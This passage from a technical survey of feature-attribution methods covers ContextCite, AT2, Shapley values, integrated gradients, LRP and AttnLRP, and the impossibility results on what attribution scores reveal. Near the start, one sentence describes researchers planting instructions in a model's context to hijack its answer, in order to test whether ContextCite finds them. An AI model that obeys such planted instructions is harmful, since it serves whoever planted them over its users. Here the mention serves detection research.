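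Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small open models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. One test deleted the top-scoring sentences and measured how far the log-probability of the original statement fell. The other measured how well the scores ranked the effects of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat attention weights, gradients, similarity of meaning and deleting one sentence at a time. Attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Both tests measure how well ContextCite estimates the effect of deletion, not whether deletion is the right notion of use. In a more practical trial, the researchers planted instructions in the text to hijack the model's answer, and ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time.

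Using fewer runs gives worse results. *SelfCite* (2025) scored ContextCite's output as citations on five datasets, using a measure that combines precision and recall. The average was 64.3 out of 100 with 32 runs and 68.9 with 256.

AT2, a successor introduced in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025), avoids most of the runs. It learns one coefficient for each of a language model's attention heads, so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention to a passage predicts the effect of removing that passage. Learning the coefficients takes about 64,000 runs of the model but is done only once. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new surrogate with many removals for each answer, even on Phi-3.5-mini, where a plain average of attention did poorly. Attention weights can therefore indicate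 importance if removals are first used to decide how much each head should count. AT2 also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out intermediate reasoning, where it scored the parts of the reasoning that affected the final answer.

One score per sentence still can't show that two sentences are redundant, or that the answer needs both. On inputs of 0 and 1, "both" equals $x_1 x_2$ and "either" equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$. A plain weighted sum lacks the product term that distinguishes them. *SPEX* (2025) adds terms for combinations, on the assumption that few of them matter. On inputs too long for methods that list every combination, it matched the model's behaviour significantly better than single scores did on all three of its datasets. In one text of 128 sentences, the group of three it ranked most important was exactly the three sentences that people had marked as relevant. *ProxySPEX*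 (2025) observes that when a large combination matters, its smaller subsets usually matter too. Using this, it needed a tenth as many runs as SPEX and reproduced the model's outputs 20% more faithfully than single scores did.

### What to put in the gap

Each of these methods has to put something where the removed part was, or close the gap. The choice can change the answer completely. Consider images of just two pixels, and a dataset of ten: four are (1, 0.6), one is (0, 0.6), four are (0, 0) and one is (1, 0). On (1, 0.6), "both" outputs 0.6. The importance of the first pixel depends on what replaces it:

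| Replacement | Value used | Average output | Importance | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | What if the pixel were black? |
| Dataset mean | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 | What if it were average? |
| Independent draw | 0 or 1, equally often | 0.3 | 0.3 | What if it came from a random other image? |
| Blur | 0.8, the mean of the two pixels | 0.4 | 0.2 | What if the contrast with its neighbour were lost? |
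| Draw given the other pixel | 1 in four cases of five | 0.48 | 0.12 | What if one had to guess it from its neighbour? |

Each of the five importances is correct for its own definition of removal. The mean and the blur also create images, (0.5, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.6), that are not in the dataset, so training did not determine what the network should do with them.

Photographs raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Replacing pixels with black does nothing to an object that is already black, and a grey square adds sharp edges of its own. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) records that some researchers have filled the square with random pixel values instead, but photographs rarely contain such squares. Tan and colleagues found that LIME's explanations change with the choice of reference. LIME's samples are also far from the original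 image, since on average half of the superpixels are missing.

Shuffling one column of a table can create rows that could not exist. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling creates pregnant men. They measured the effect on importance rankings using simulated data, in which the outcome was a known weighted sum of ten features. The first five features each had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9. A random forest and a small neural network, each trained on 2,000 examples, should have given the first five features equal importance. Instead, permutation importance ranked the two correlated features above the other three, and often above a feature with a true weight of 1.2. Shuffling had paired high values of one correlated feature with low values of the other, a combination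 the models had almost never seen in training. When the features were independent, the ranking was correct. A linear model ranked the features correctly with or without the correlation, because it extrapolates linearly and the true relationship was linear.

Drawing the replacement value given the other features avoids most impossible inputs, but it requires estimating which values are likely. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, rescale each feature to follow a bell curve, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back to the original scale. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the rescaled features follow a multivariate bell curve. Real tables may not meet that condition, especially if they have yes-or-no columns such as pregnancy.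 Another of their methods keeps every altered row close to a real one by moving each value only to the edges of a narrow interval around it.

Conditional draws produce more realistic inputs, but they are not always the better choice. Suppose a lender's network reads only a person's postcode, and a second column in the data contains an exact copy of it. A conditional draw can only replace the postcode with the same postcode, so its importance is zero. Borgonovo and colleagues describe the conditional measure as the importance of the information that a feature doesn't share with the others. Independent draws give the postcode a positive score. In the idealised case of a perfect model and squared error, that score is zero only if the model's output doesn't depend on the feature. An auditor checking the lender for forbidden inputs therefore has reason to prefer independent draws, even though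 they create unrealistic rows. Sarpong and Commey note that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent.

Language models face the same choice. ContextCite deletes a sentence and closes the gap, which usually leaves readable text but may strand a "she" or a "however". AT2 leaves the sentence in place and blocks the model's attention to it. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, replace one token of a prompt $p$ with every possible token, weighted by its probability given the rest of the prompt. The score of the token at position $\mu$ compares the probability of the response $r$ with and without knowledge of that token:

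$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\Pr(r \mid p \text{ with token } \mu \text{ unknown})}$$

The language model itself supplies all the probabilities, so there is no separate estimate of what is likely. Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on eight models but only seven prompts, too few to show how it compares with deletion in general. The score also has the same limitation as conditional draws. In a question about the height of the Eiffel Tower, "Tower" would score close to zero because the rest of the question makes it predictable.

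## Importance as a share of the output: Shapley values, integrated gradients and relevance propagation

Both toy networks output 0 on (0, 0) and 1 on (1, 1), so there is a difference of 1 to account for. Removing one feature at a time gave scores that add up to 0 for "either" and 2 for "both". Completeness is the requirement that the scores add up to the difference itself. For a baseline $x'$ and scores $\phi_i$,

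$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

If the baseline is a distribution of inputs, the average output over that distribution replaces $f(x')$, as in the definition in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

Complete scores have the same units as the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes this as especially desirable where people use the output as a number, such as an insurance premium that a network computes from a customer's credit record. If the premium is 200 dollars above that of the baseline customer, complete scores split the 200 dollars among the entries in the record. But giving all 200 dollars to one entry would also satisfy completeness, so a method needs a further principle for dividing the total.

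### The Shapley value

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. To apply it to a network, treat the features as players and let $v(S)$ be the output when only the features in the set $S$ are present and the rest take their baseline values. Add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it arrives. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value is the average over all possible orders. With $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, this comes to

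$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before feature $i$. Two features have only two orders, so the toy networks at (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0) are quick to work out:

| Order | either: $x_1$ | either: $x_2$ | both: $x_1$ | both: $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
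| $x_1$, then $x_2$ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

In "either", the feature added first gets all the credit, and in "both", the feature added last does, but the averages over the possible orders are the same.

The case for this particular average rests on four axioms:

- *Completeness*, which game theorists call efficiency.
- *Symmetry*: two features that make the same difference to every set get the same score.
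- *Dummy*: a feature that makes no difference to any set gets a score of 0.
- *Linearity*: if $v$ is a weighted sum of two games, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores.

Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. Suppose a game has value 1 if every feature in some set $T$ is present and 0 otherwise. Features outside $T$ score 0 by the dummy axiom. Those in $T$ have equal scores by symmetry, and these add up to 1 by completeness, so each is $1/|T|$. Every other game with value 0 when no feature is present can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of these simple games, so linearity fixes its scores.

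The toy network "both" is the simple game for the pair, so its scores are (½, ½). On inputs of 0 and 1, the toy network "either" equals $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$, so its scores are (1, 0) + (0, 1) − (½, ½) = (½, ½).

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) on a different set of requirements. The main one besides completeness is consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution grows or stays the same in every combination of features, its score must not fall. Using a theorem from 1985, they prove that only Shapley values meet the requirements within the class of scores they consider. LIME's scores belong to that class but do not meet the requirements under its usual settings. For example, with a factor of 0.25 per removed feature, its scores for "either" added up to only 0.4.

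The uniqueness result is only as persuasive as its axioms, and linearity is the hardest to justify. It is mathematically convenient, but a person trying to understand one network has no obvious reason to care how its scores relate to those of a sum of two networks. Consistency is more intuitive. Lundberg and Lee report that SHAP values matched human intuition better than several earlier methods in user studies, but this is evidence only that people find the explanations plausible.

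### KernelSHAP

The formula needs the output for every set of features, so it takes $2^d$ runs of the network. That is about a million runs for twenty features and a billion for thirty. Averaging over a random sample of orders takes fewer runs, but each order still requires one run per feature. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels would need 10,000 runs for a single order.

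KernelSHAP estimates all the scores together by fitting a linear surrogate, as LIME does. Lundberg and Lee drop LIME's penalty on the coefficients and replace its closeness weights with

$$\pi(S) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

where $\binom{d}{|S|}$ is the number of sets of that size. They prove that a fit to all sets with these weights returns exactly the Shapley values. The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate has to match the outputs for those two exactly, which guarantees completeness. With four features, a set of one or three gets a weight of ¼ and a set of two gets ⅛. LIME's weights only fall as more features go missing, whereas these rise again when few features are left.

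For the toy networks, completeness requires the two coefficients to add up to 1. Within that constraint, the surrogate must match the outputs with one feature present as closely as possible. Those outputs are 1 and 1 for "either" and 0 and 0 for "both", and for each network the closest fit has coefficients of ½ and ½.

Fitting to all $2^d$ sets would save no computation, so in practice KernelSHAP fits to a random sample of them, and its results can differ between runs. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an earlier paper by Lundberg and Lee, reports that the regression gives much more accurate estimates than averaging over sampled orders for non-linear models such as a dense decision tree over ten features.

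### Credit for a feature the network ignores

The axioms apply to $v$, and there is more than one way to get $v$ from a network. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values with a conditional expectation, the average output over inputs that share the known values:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

This can give credit to a feature that the network never uses. Suppose a lender's network outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$. Half of all applicants have $x_1 = 1$, and whichever value $x_1$ has, $x_2$ matches it for nine applicants in ten. For an applicant with (1, 1), the average output is 0.5 if neither feature is known, 0.9 if only $x_2$ is known, and 1 if $x_1$ is known. The Shapley values are then

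$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12(1 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 0.9) = 0.3, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac12(0.9 - 0.5) + \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.2$$

The network ignores $x_2$, but $x_2$ still gets two fifths of the credit because knowing it helps predict the output. This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, since $x_2$ changes $v$. But if $x_2$ recorded race, a reader could easily take the 0.2 as proof that the network uses race. Rudin finds this mistake in ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS.

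Drawing the missing features independently of the known ones avoids this. Sarpong and Commey call the result the interventional value function. Knowing $x_2$ alone then leaves the average output at 0.5, and the scores are (0.5, 0). KernelSHAP in its usual form also assumes independent features, so it estimates the interventional scores, even though Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional scores. A study that reports "SHAP values" for correlated features therefore needs to state which of the two it computed.

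If one feature is an exact copy of the other, rather than usually matching it, the conditional Shapley values are 0.25 each. Removing one column at a time and replacing it with conditional draws gave the copied postcode an importance of zero, but the Shapley value also counts the orders in which the postcode is added before its copy, so the two features split the attribution.

### Integrated gradients

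Sundararajan and colleagues divide the output with slopes instead of sets. Their method, integrated gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages each feature's slope along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $g(\alpha) = f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))$ be the output at a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the line. By the chain rule,

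$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $g(1) - g(0) = f(x) - f(x')$ on the left and the sum of the scores on the right. The result still holds with ReLUs if the line crosses their corners only at isolated points.

For the toy networks, the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) consists of the points $(\alpha, \alpha)$, where the features add up to $2\alpha$. "Either" has a slope of 1 for each feature until $\alpha = ½$ and 0 afterwards, so each score is ½. "Both" has slopes of 0 until $\alpha = ½$ and 1 afterwards, so each score is again ½. At (1, 0), the gradient of "either" gave $x_1$ no importance, but the slope for $x_1$ is 1 along the line to that input, so integrated gradients gives the correct scores, (1, 0).

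Software replaces the integral with an average over $m$ evenly spaced points. For "either" at (1, 1), 20 points give 0.45 per feature, a total of 0.9, and 100 points give a total of 0.98. The shortfall is easy to detect because the correct total is known. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend comparing the two totals, and found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to come within 5% of the correct one, although a translation network needed 100 to 1,000.

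They used the method to find a fault in a network that predicted whether a molecule would be active against a given target. Several atoms in the same molecule had identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms, because the architecture treated atoms alike if they had the same type and the same number of bonds of each kind. In a question classifier, the scores showed that the word "charles" served as a cue for a yes-or-no answer.

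Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ at the input (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients follows the straight line between the two points, where $x_1$ is always the smaller feature, so $x_1$ gets the whole output of 1. The Shapley value is (½, ½), because the output rises only when the second feature is changed, whichever order is used. Both attributions sum to the output, and they call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one. Changing one feature at a time also traces a path from the baseline to the input, but one with corners, and the Shapley value averages over all such paths. Those paths pass through mixtures of the baseline and the input that may be unlike anything in the training data, though the faded versions of the input along the straight line may be unusual too.

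Sundararajan and colleagues argued that integrated gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable features alike. They also cited a theorem from economics to show that only path-based methods satisfy certain other axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that later work found counterexamples to the 2017 uniqueness claims. They provide four sets of axioms that each identify the method uniquely. One set combines completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom with a condition they call symmetric monotonicity.

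### Black pixels

Any feature that equals its baseline scores zero, because its score is multiplied by $(x_i - x'_i)$. For image networks, Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-black baseline, because a black image contains no objects. Every black pixel of the input then scores zero, as it does in maps made by multiplying slopes by pixel values if black is 0.

A network that computes $\text{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ on a two-pixel image shows the effect. It detects a dark left pixel beside a bright right one, so it outputs 1 on the image (0, 1). With a black baseline, (0, 0), integrated gradients gives scores of (0, 1), crediting only the bright pixel. With a white baseline, (1, 1), it gives scores of (1, 0), crediting only the dark pixel. The network outputs 0 on both baselines, so its output gives no reason to prefer either. The Shapley values change in the same way, and completeness holds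 in every case.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach and colleagues introduced layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, in 2015. It starts with the output, which it calls relevance, and passes it backwards through the layers. Each neuron divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what each contributed to the neuron's weighted sum. If $x_i$ is the activation of an input, $w_{ij}$ its weight to neuron $j$, $b_j$ the bias and $R_j$ the neuron's relevance, then

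$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_k x_k w_{kj} + b_j$$

Suppose a neuron has no bias and two inputs, with activations of 1 and 2 and weights of 3 and 1. The inputs contribute 3 and 2, so a relevance of 5 splits into 3 and 2. If the layers above had assigned the neuron a relevance of 10, the split would be 6 and 4. A ReLU has one input and one output, so relevance passes through it unchanged.

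The small number $\varepsilon$ guards against division by a number close to zero. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, and without $\varepsilon$ a relevance of 1 would become 30 and −29. Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 halves both figures, but they then add up to 0.5, so half the relevance is lost. A variant, the γ-rule, gives extra weight to positive contributions, which reduces this kind of noise in deep image networks.

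Biases also receive a share of the relevance. In "both" at (1, 1), the neuron's input is 1 + 1 − 1, so with $\varepsilon$ close to 0 each feature gets 1 and the bias gets −1. In "either", the neuron is inactive and all the relevance goes to the constant 1 in the output, so the features get (0, 0). These scores match the gradient's. Sarpong and Commey list the general result that, in ReLU networks without biases, the rule with $\varepsilon$ amounts to multiplying each feature by its slope. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a version of LRP for transformers, mentions the option of dividing a bias's share equally among the inputs to its layer, which gives (½, ½) for both toy networks.

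DeepLIFT, a close relative, runs the network on both the input and a baseline and propagates the differences between the two. At each ReLU it uses the ratio of the change in output to the change in input. In "either", going from (0, 0) to (1, 1) takes the neuron's input from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, a ratio of ½. In "both", the input goes from −1 to 1 and the output from 0 to 1, again a ratio of ½. DeepLIFT therefore gives every feature ½, without an integral or special treatment of biases. Lundberg and Lee note that LRP is equivalent to DeepLIFT with the reference activation of every neuron set to zero. They also propose Deep SHAP, which computes Shapley values for small parts of a network and combines them by passing them backwards as DeepLIFT does.

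Both methods depend on how a network arranges its calculation. Sundararajan and colleagues give two networks that compute the same function:

$$\text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big), \qquad \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At the input (3, 1), both networks output 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), DeepLIFT's scores are (1.5, −0.5) for the left network and (2, −1) for the right. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both, because slopes depend only on the function. Training could produce either network by chance, so Sundararajan and colleagues regard any difference in the scores as a defect. Their argument is convincing if the question is how the output depends on the input, but somebody who wants to trace the computation through particular neurons might expect different networks to have different explanations.

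On tabular data, the choice of method can make little difference. Suwa, Silveira e Silva and Grisci (2026), in *Post-Hoc Feature Selection Layer for Neural Networks Interpretability*, trained networks on artificial data in which 30 of 100 features carried information. Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and a gradient-based version of SHAP each placed 96–99% of those features in their top 30. Removing one feature at a time, which does not satisfy completeness, scored in the same range, so the test provides no evidence that completeness helps to find relevant features. The methods were less stable on a table of word counts from 5,172 emails. When Suwa and colleagues retrained the network on different portions of the data, the overlap between each method's lists of top 100 words averaged between 0.38 and 0.49, where 1 means identical lists. Some of that variation may come from the networks themselves.

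### Relevance in attention layers

The standard LRP rule assumes a neuron with fixed weights. In the attention layers of a transformer, the weights depend on the input. The layer computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with every token's key to get raw scores, turns these into attention weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted sum of the values:

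$$A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad O = AV$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a key. In the product $AV$, both factors carry information from the input, so it is unclear how to divide the relevance between them. The softmax is also awkward, because with $n$ raw scores of zero it still outputs $1/n$ for each, as if it had a bias. Transformers also contain normalisation layers, which divide activations by a measure of their spread. With the usual settings, a linear approximation of such a layer assigns over 99% of the relevance to a bias term.

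Early adaptations avoided these problems instead of solving them. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) used LRP to score attention heads in a translation model but did not continue to the input words. In 2022 Ali and colleagues introduced what is now known as CP-LRP, which treats the attention weights and the normalising factor as constants and so reduces an attention layer to an ordinary weighted sum. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, not in the layers of ordinary neurons between them.

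AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, gives half the relevance of a product to each factor. Suppose two tokens have attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 and values of 4 and 8. The tokens then contribute 3 and 2 to an output of 5. CP-LRP assigns relevances of 3 and 2 to the values and none to the attention weights, whereas AttnLRP assigns 1.5 and 1 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights.

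The attention weights' relevance then has to pass back through the softmax. With raw scores $u_i$, softmax outputs $s_i$ and incoming relevances $R_i$, the rule is

$$R_{u_i} = u_i\Big(R_i - s_i \sum_j R_j\Big)$$

Raw scores of 1.1 and 0 produce weights of about 0.75 and 0.25, so the first raw score receives a relevance of $1.1 \times (1.5 - 0.75 \times 2.5)$, or about −0.41. This is negative because more attention to the first token means less attention to the second, which has the larger value. CP-LRP cannot detect this effect. The raw scores receive −0.41 in total although 2.5 arrived, and a notional bias absorbs the remainder. Achtibat and colleagues count that remainder as preserved, but the relevance scores of the input tokens need not add up to the output. Like Ali and colleagues, they pass relevance through normalisation layers unchanged.

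To compare methods, Achtibat and colleagues replaced the most relevant parts of an input first, then repeated the test with the least relevant first, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. Higher is better:

| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7B, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
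| Attention combined with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | too costly | too costly |

AttnLRP had the best score in every column, but for images most of the gain over CP-LRP came from the γ-rule. When Achtibat and colleagues added that rule to CP-LRP, its score rose from 2.53 to 6.06. The new attention rules seem to matter more in the language model. LRP also takes little compute, since one backward pass gives the relevance of every token and every neuron inside the network.

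Achtibat and colleagues used the relevance of neurons to study how Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One highly relevant neuron also responded to sentences about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly amplified a neuron associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the amplified neuron can steer the output, but because they changed both neurons at once, it does not show how much the cold-weather neuron had contributed.

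### Later comparisons

When a network multiplies several inputs, their AttnLRP scores depend on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of $x_1x_2x_3$ at (2, 3, 4), which equals 24. If the network computes $(x_1x_2)x_3$, splitting the relevance in half at each step gives (6, 6, 12). If it computes $x_1(x_2x_3)$, the same rule gives (12, 6, 6). Integrated gradients and the Shapley value, with a baseline of zeros, give (8, 8, 8) in both cases. The paper also compares two small attention networks without a softmax that multiply the same matrices in different orders. Although the networks compute the same function, their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

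They also compared the scores with the effect of hiding one token at a time, the "leave-one-out" of their title. On short film reviews with BERT, an older language model, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and −0.05 for integrated gradients. Ignoring the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers. On longer reviews CP-LRP and AttnLRP were almost level, at 0.26 and 0.25. These results don't establish that CP-LRP is more faithful in general, because hiding one token at a time misses redundancy. On a test much like Achtibat and colleagues' own, AttnLRP scored slightly higher than CP-LRP on the short reviews (0.83 against 0.79) but lower on the long ones (6.36 against 6.75). You and colleagues suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single operations, which would give each factor an equal third in the three-factor example.

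*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) applies AttnLRP to failures of language models on realistic benchmarks and compares it with CP-LRP and plain gradients on 60 of them. AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP. In one case, a model had to write an itinerary for Japan in Shakespearean style without commas, and both LRP methods assigned more importance to words such as "not allowed" and "commas" than the gradient did. Those are the words a person would pick, so the example is mainly evidence of plausibility.

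Other work extends LRP to new kinds of network. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies rules to each elementary operation that the software records, instead of to each type of layer. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses a form of AttnLRP on forecasting models and averages the size of each variable's relevance over many inputs to turn local explanations into a global one.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compares LRP with integrated gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, attention and random scores in transformers trained on the gene activity of individual cells. It then selects the most faithful combination of LRP rules for each architecture. The test masks genes according to relevance scores from a separate set of cells, so the ranking has to hold beyond the cells that produced it. In one model, STATE, replacing AttnLRP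 with a simpler attention rule produced nearly the same ranking of genes, with a rank correlation of 0.999 on the same cells and 0.946 for relevance across all cells.

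## What an attribution score allows one to infer

At the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0), Shapley values and integrated gradients give both toy networks scores of (½, ½). Raising $x_1$ to 1.1 leaves the output of "either" at 1 but raises the output of "both" to 1.1. Setting $x_1$ to 0 also changes only the output of "both". Someone who knew only the scores could not predict any of these results.

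A handful of scores can't fully describe a network, so some different networks must have the same scores. In a 2022 preprint later published in *PNAS*, Bilodeau and colleagues proved the stronger result that, for any two local behaviours someone wants to tell apart, there are two networks that each show one of them and have the same scores. The result covers both SHAP and integrated gradients.

### A theorem about guessing

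A person may want to know whether a network's output rises or falls as one feature increases from $\delta$ below its current value to $\delta$ above it, with the other features fixed. They need a rule that turns the attribution scores into an answer, and the rule may include some randomness. Its specificity is the lowest probability, over all networks whose output rises, that it answers "rises". Its sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all networks whose output falls, that it answers "falls". A perfect rule scores 1 on both, a coin toss scores ½ on both, and always answering "rises" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0.

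The theorem has four premises:

- *Completeness*: the scores add up to the output minus the average output over the baseline.
- *Linearity*, in a narrower sense than the Shapley axiom of that name: if the network is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.
- *A rich class of models*: it contains functions that behave in any given way near the input and consist of straight pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size can do this, because they are made of straight pieces.
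- *A baseline that reaches outside the neighbourhood*: if the baseline is the training data, one example outside it is enough.

Under these premises, every rule satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

so no rule is guaranteed to do better than guessing. A rule that recognises every falling network at least 90% of the time must, for some rising network, give the right answer at most 10% of the time.

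The proof builds networks that differ near the input and then adjusts their slopes further away until the scores match. Take one feature with value 1, a baseline of 0 and a neighbourhood from 0.8 to 1.2. With a single feature, completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$, whichever method computes it. Four functions then cover every combination of behaviour and score:

| Behaviour from 0.8 to 1.2 | Slope from 0 to 0.8 | $f(0)$ | $f(1)$ | Score |
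|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises with slope 1 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Falls with slope −1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rises with slope 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Falls with slope −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

A feature can have a score of 1 whether the function rises or falls, and the same is true of a score of 0. For several features, one can add such functions together, and linearity guarantees that each feature keeps its score. Two networks can therefore share the same scores while one rises and the other falls in a given feature. If a rule returns "falls" with probability $t$ for those scores, it does so for both networks, so its sensitivity is at most $t$ and its specificity at most $1 - t$.

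The theorem concerns what a person can learn from scores that satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey misread it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both of these.

This doesn't apply to the input gradient, which uses no baseline and isn't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient correctly distinguishes nearly flat from steeper behaviour if the neighbourhood is small enough. The required size depends on the network and can't be determined from the gradient alone.

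### Worst cases and typical cases

Specificity and sensitivity are defined by the least favourable network, and an obvious objection is that training may never produce such a network. Bilodeau and colleagues reply that a statistical test has to meet the same standard, since its error rate must hold for every possibility it is meant to exclude. They also give a result about averages. Consider the functions $f(x) = ax^n - x$ at $x = 1$, with $n$ fixed at 2 or more and $a$ drawn from a standard bell curve. The slope there is $na - 1$, and completeness makes the score

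$$a\big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X^n]\big) - \big(1 - \mathbb{E}[X]\big)$$

where $X$ is drawn from the baseline. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}[X] = 0$ and that $\mathbb{E}[X^n]$ lies between ½ and 1. The slope is positive once $a$ exceeds $1/n$, which is at most ½, but the score becomes positive only at some value of $a$ above 2. Whenever $a$ falls between ½ and 2, which happens about 29% of the time, the score has the wrong sign.

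The preprint's proposition omits the condition on $\mathbb{E}[X]$ because its proof drops that term. Without the condition, the claim can fail. If every baseline value is 0.8 and $n = 2$, for example, the signs disagree only about 2% of the time. Tabular data often satisfy the condition because columns are commonly shifted to have a mean of zero. But the result covers only one small family of curves, so what happens in trained networks is an empirical question.

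Bilodeau and colleagues tested five tables (on wines, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and the age of abalone) and three sets of small images: handwritten digits, items of clothing, and the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset they trained ten networks from different random seeds and explained 20 test inputs per network. They then moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its range in each direction, and recorded the true outputs. The scores had to answer two questions:

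- *Recourse*, meaning what a person should change to get a better result: does raising the feature give a higher average output than lowering it? The rule answers yes if the score is above a threshold.
- *Spurious features*: does the output depend noticeably on the feature near this input, as it would if a classifier of X-rays relied on a watermark? The rule answers yes if the size of the score is above a threshold.

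Across 40 thresholds, SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME that samples small random changes did much better on some tables but failed on others. On images, every method performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks trained on tables were simple enough for a slope to be a good guide. The image tests covered single pixels, which usually have very little effect on the output, so the results may be less informative about larger regions.

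The recourse rule also ignores the applicant's difference from the baseline, which the user knows. Suppose a lender's score rises by 1 for every extra thousand of income, the average income is 30 thousand, and an applicant earns 20 thousand. With the average as the baseline, income gets an attribution score of −10. The rule treats this negative score as a reason to lower income, although raising it would help. Dividing the attribution score by the applicant's difference from the baseline, also −10, gives the correct slope of 1. With the lowest income as the baseline, the problem can't arise, because no applicant earns less. That may be why integrated gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with zero, which was the mean in the rescaled tables. So for tables, the experiments are better evidence against a common way of reading attribution scores than against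 the scores themselves. The theorem still holds, because it covers any rule, including one that uses the difference from the baseline.

### What a share can and cannot support

Another reply is that nobody designed these scores to predict local changes. For both toy networks, (½, ½) is a reasonable way to divide up the output. Sarpong and Commey take roughly this view when they argue that a score has meaning only relative to its baseline and its definition of absence.

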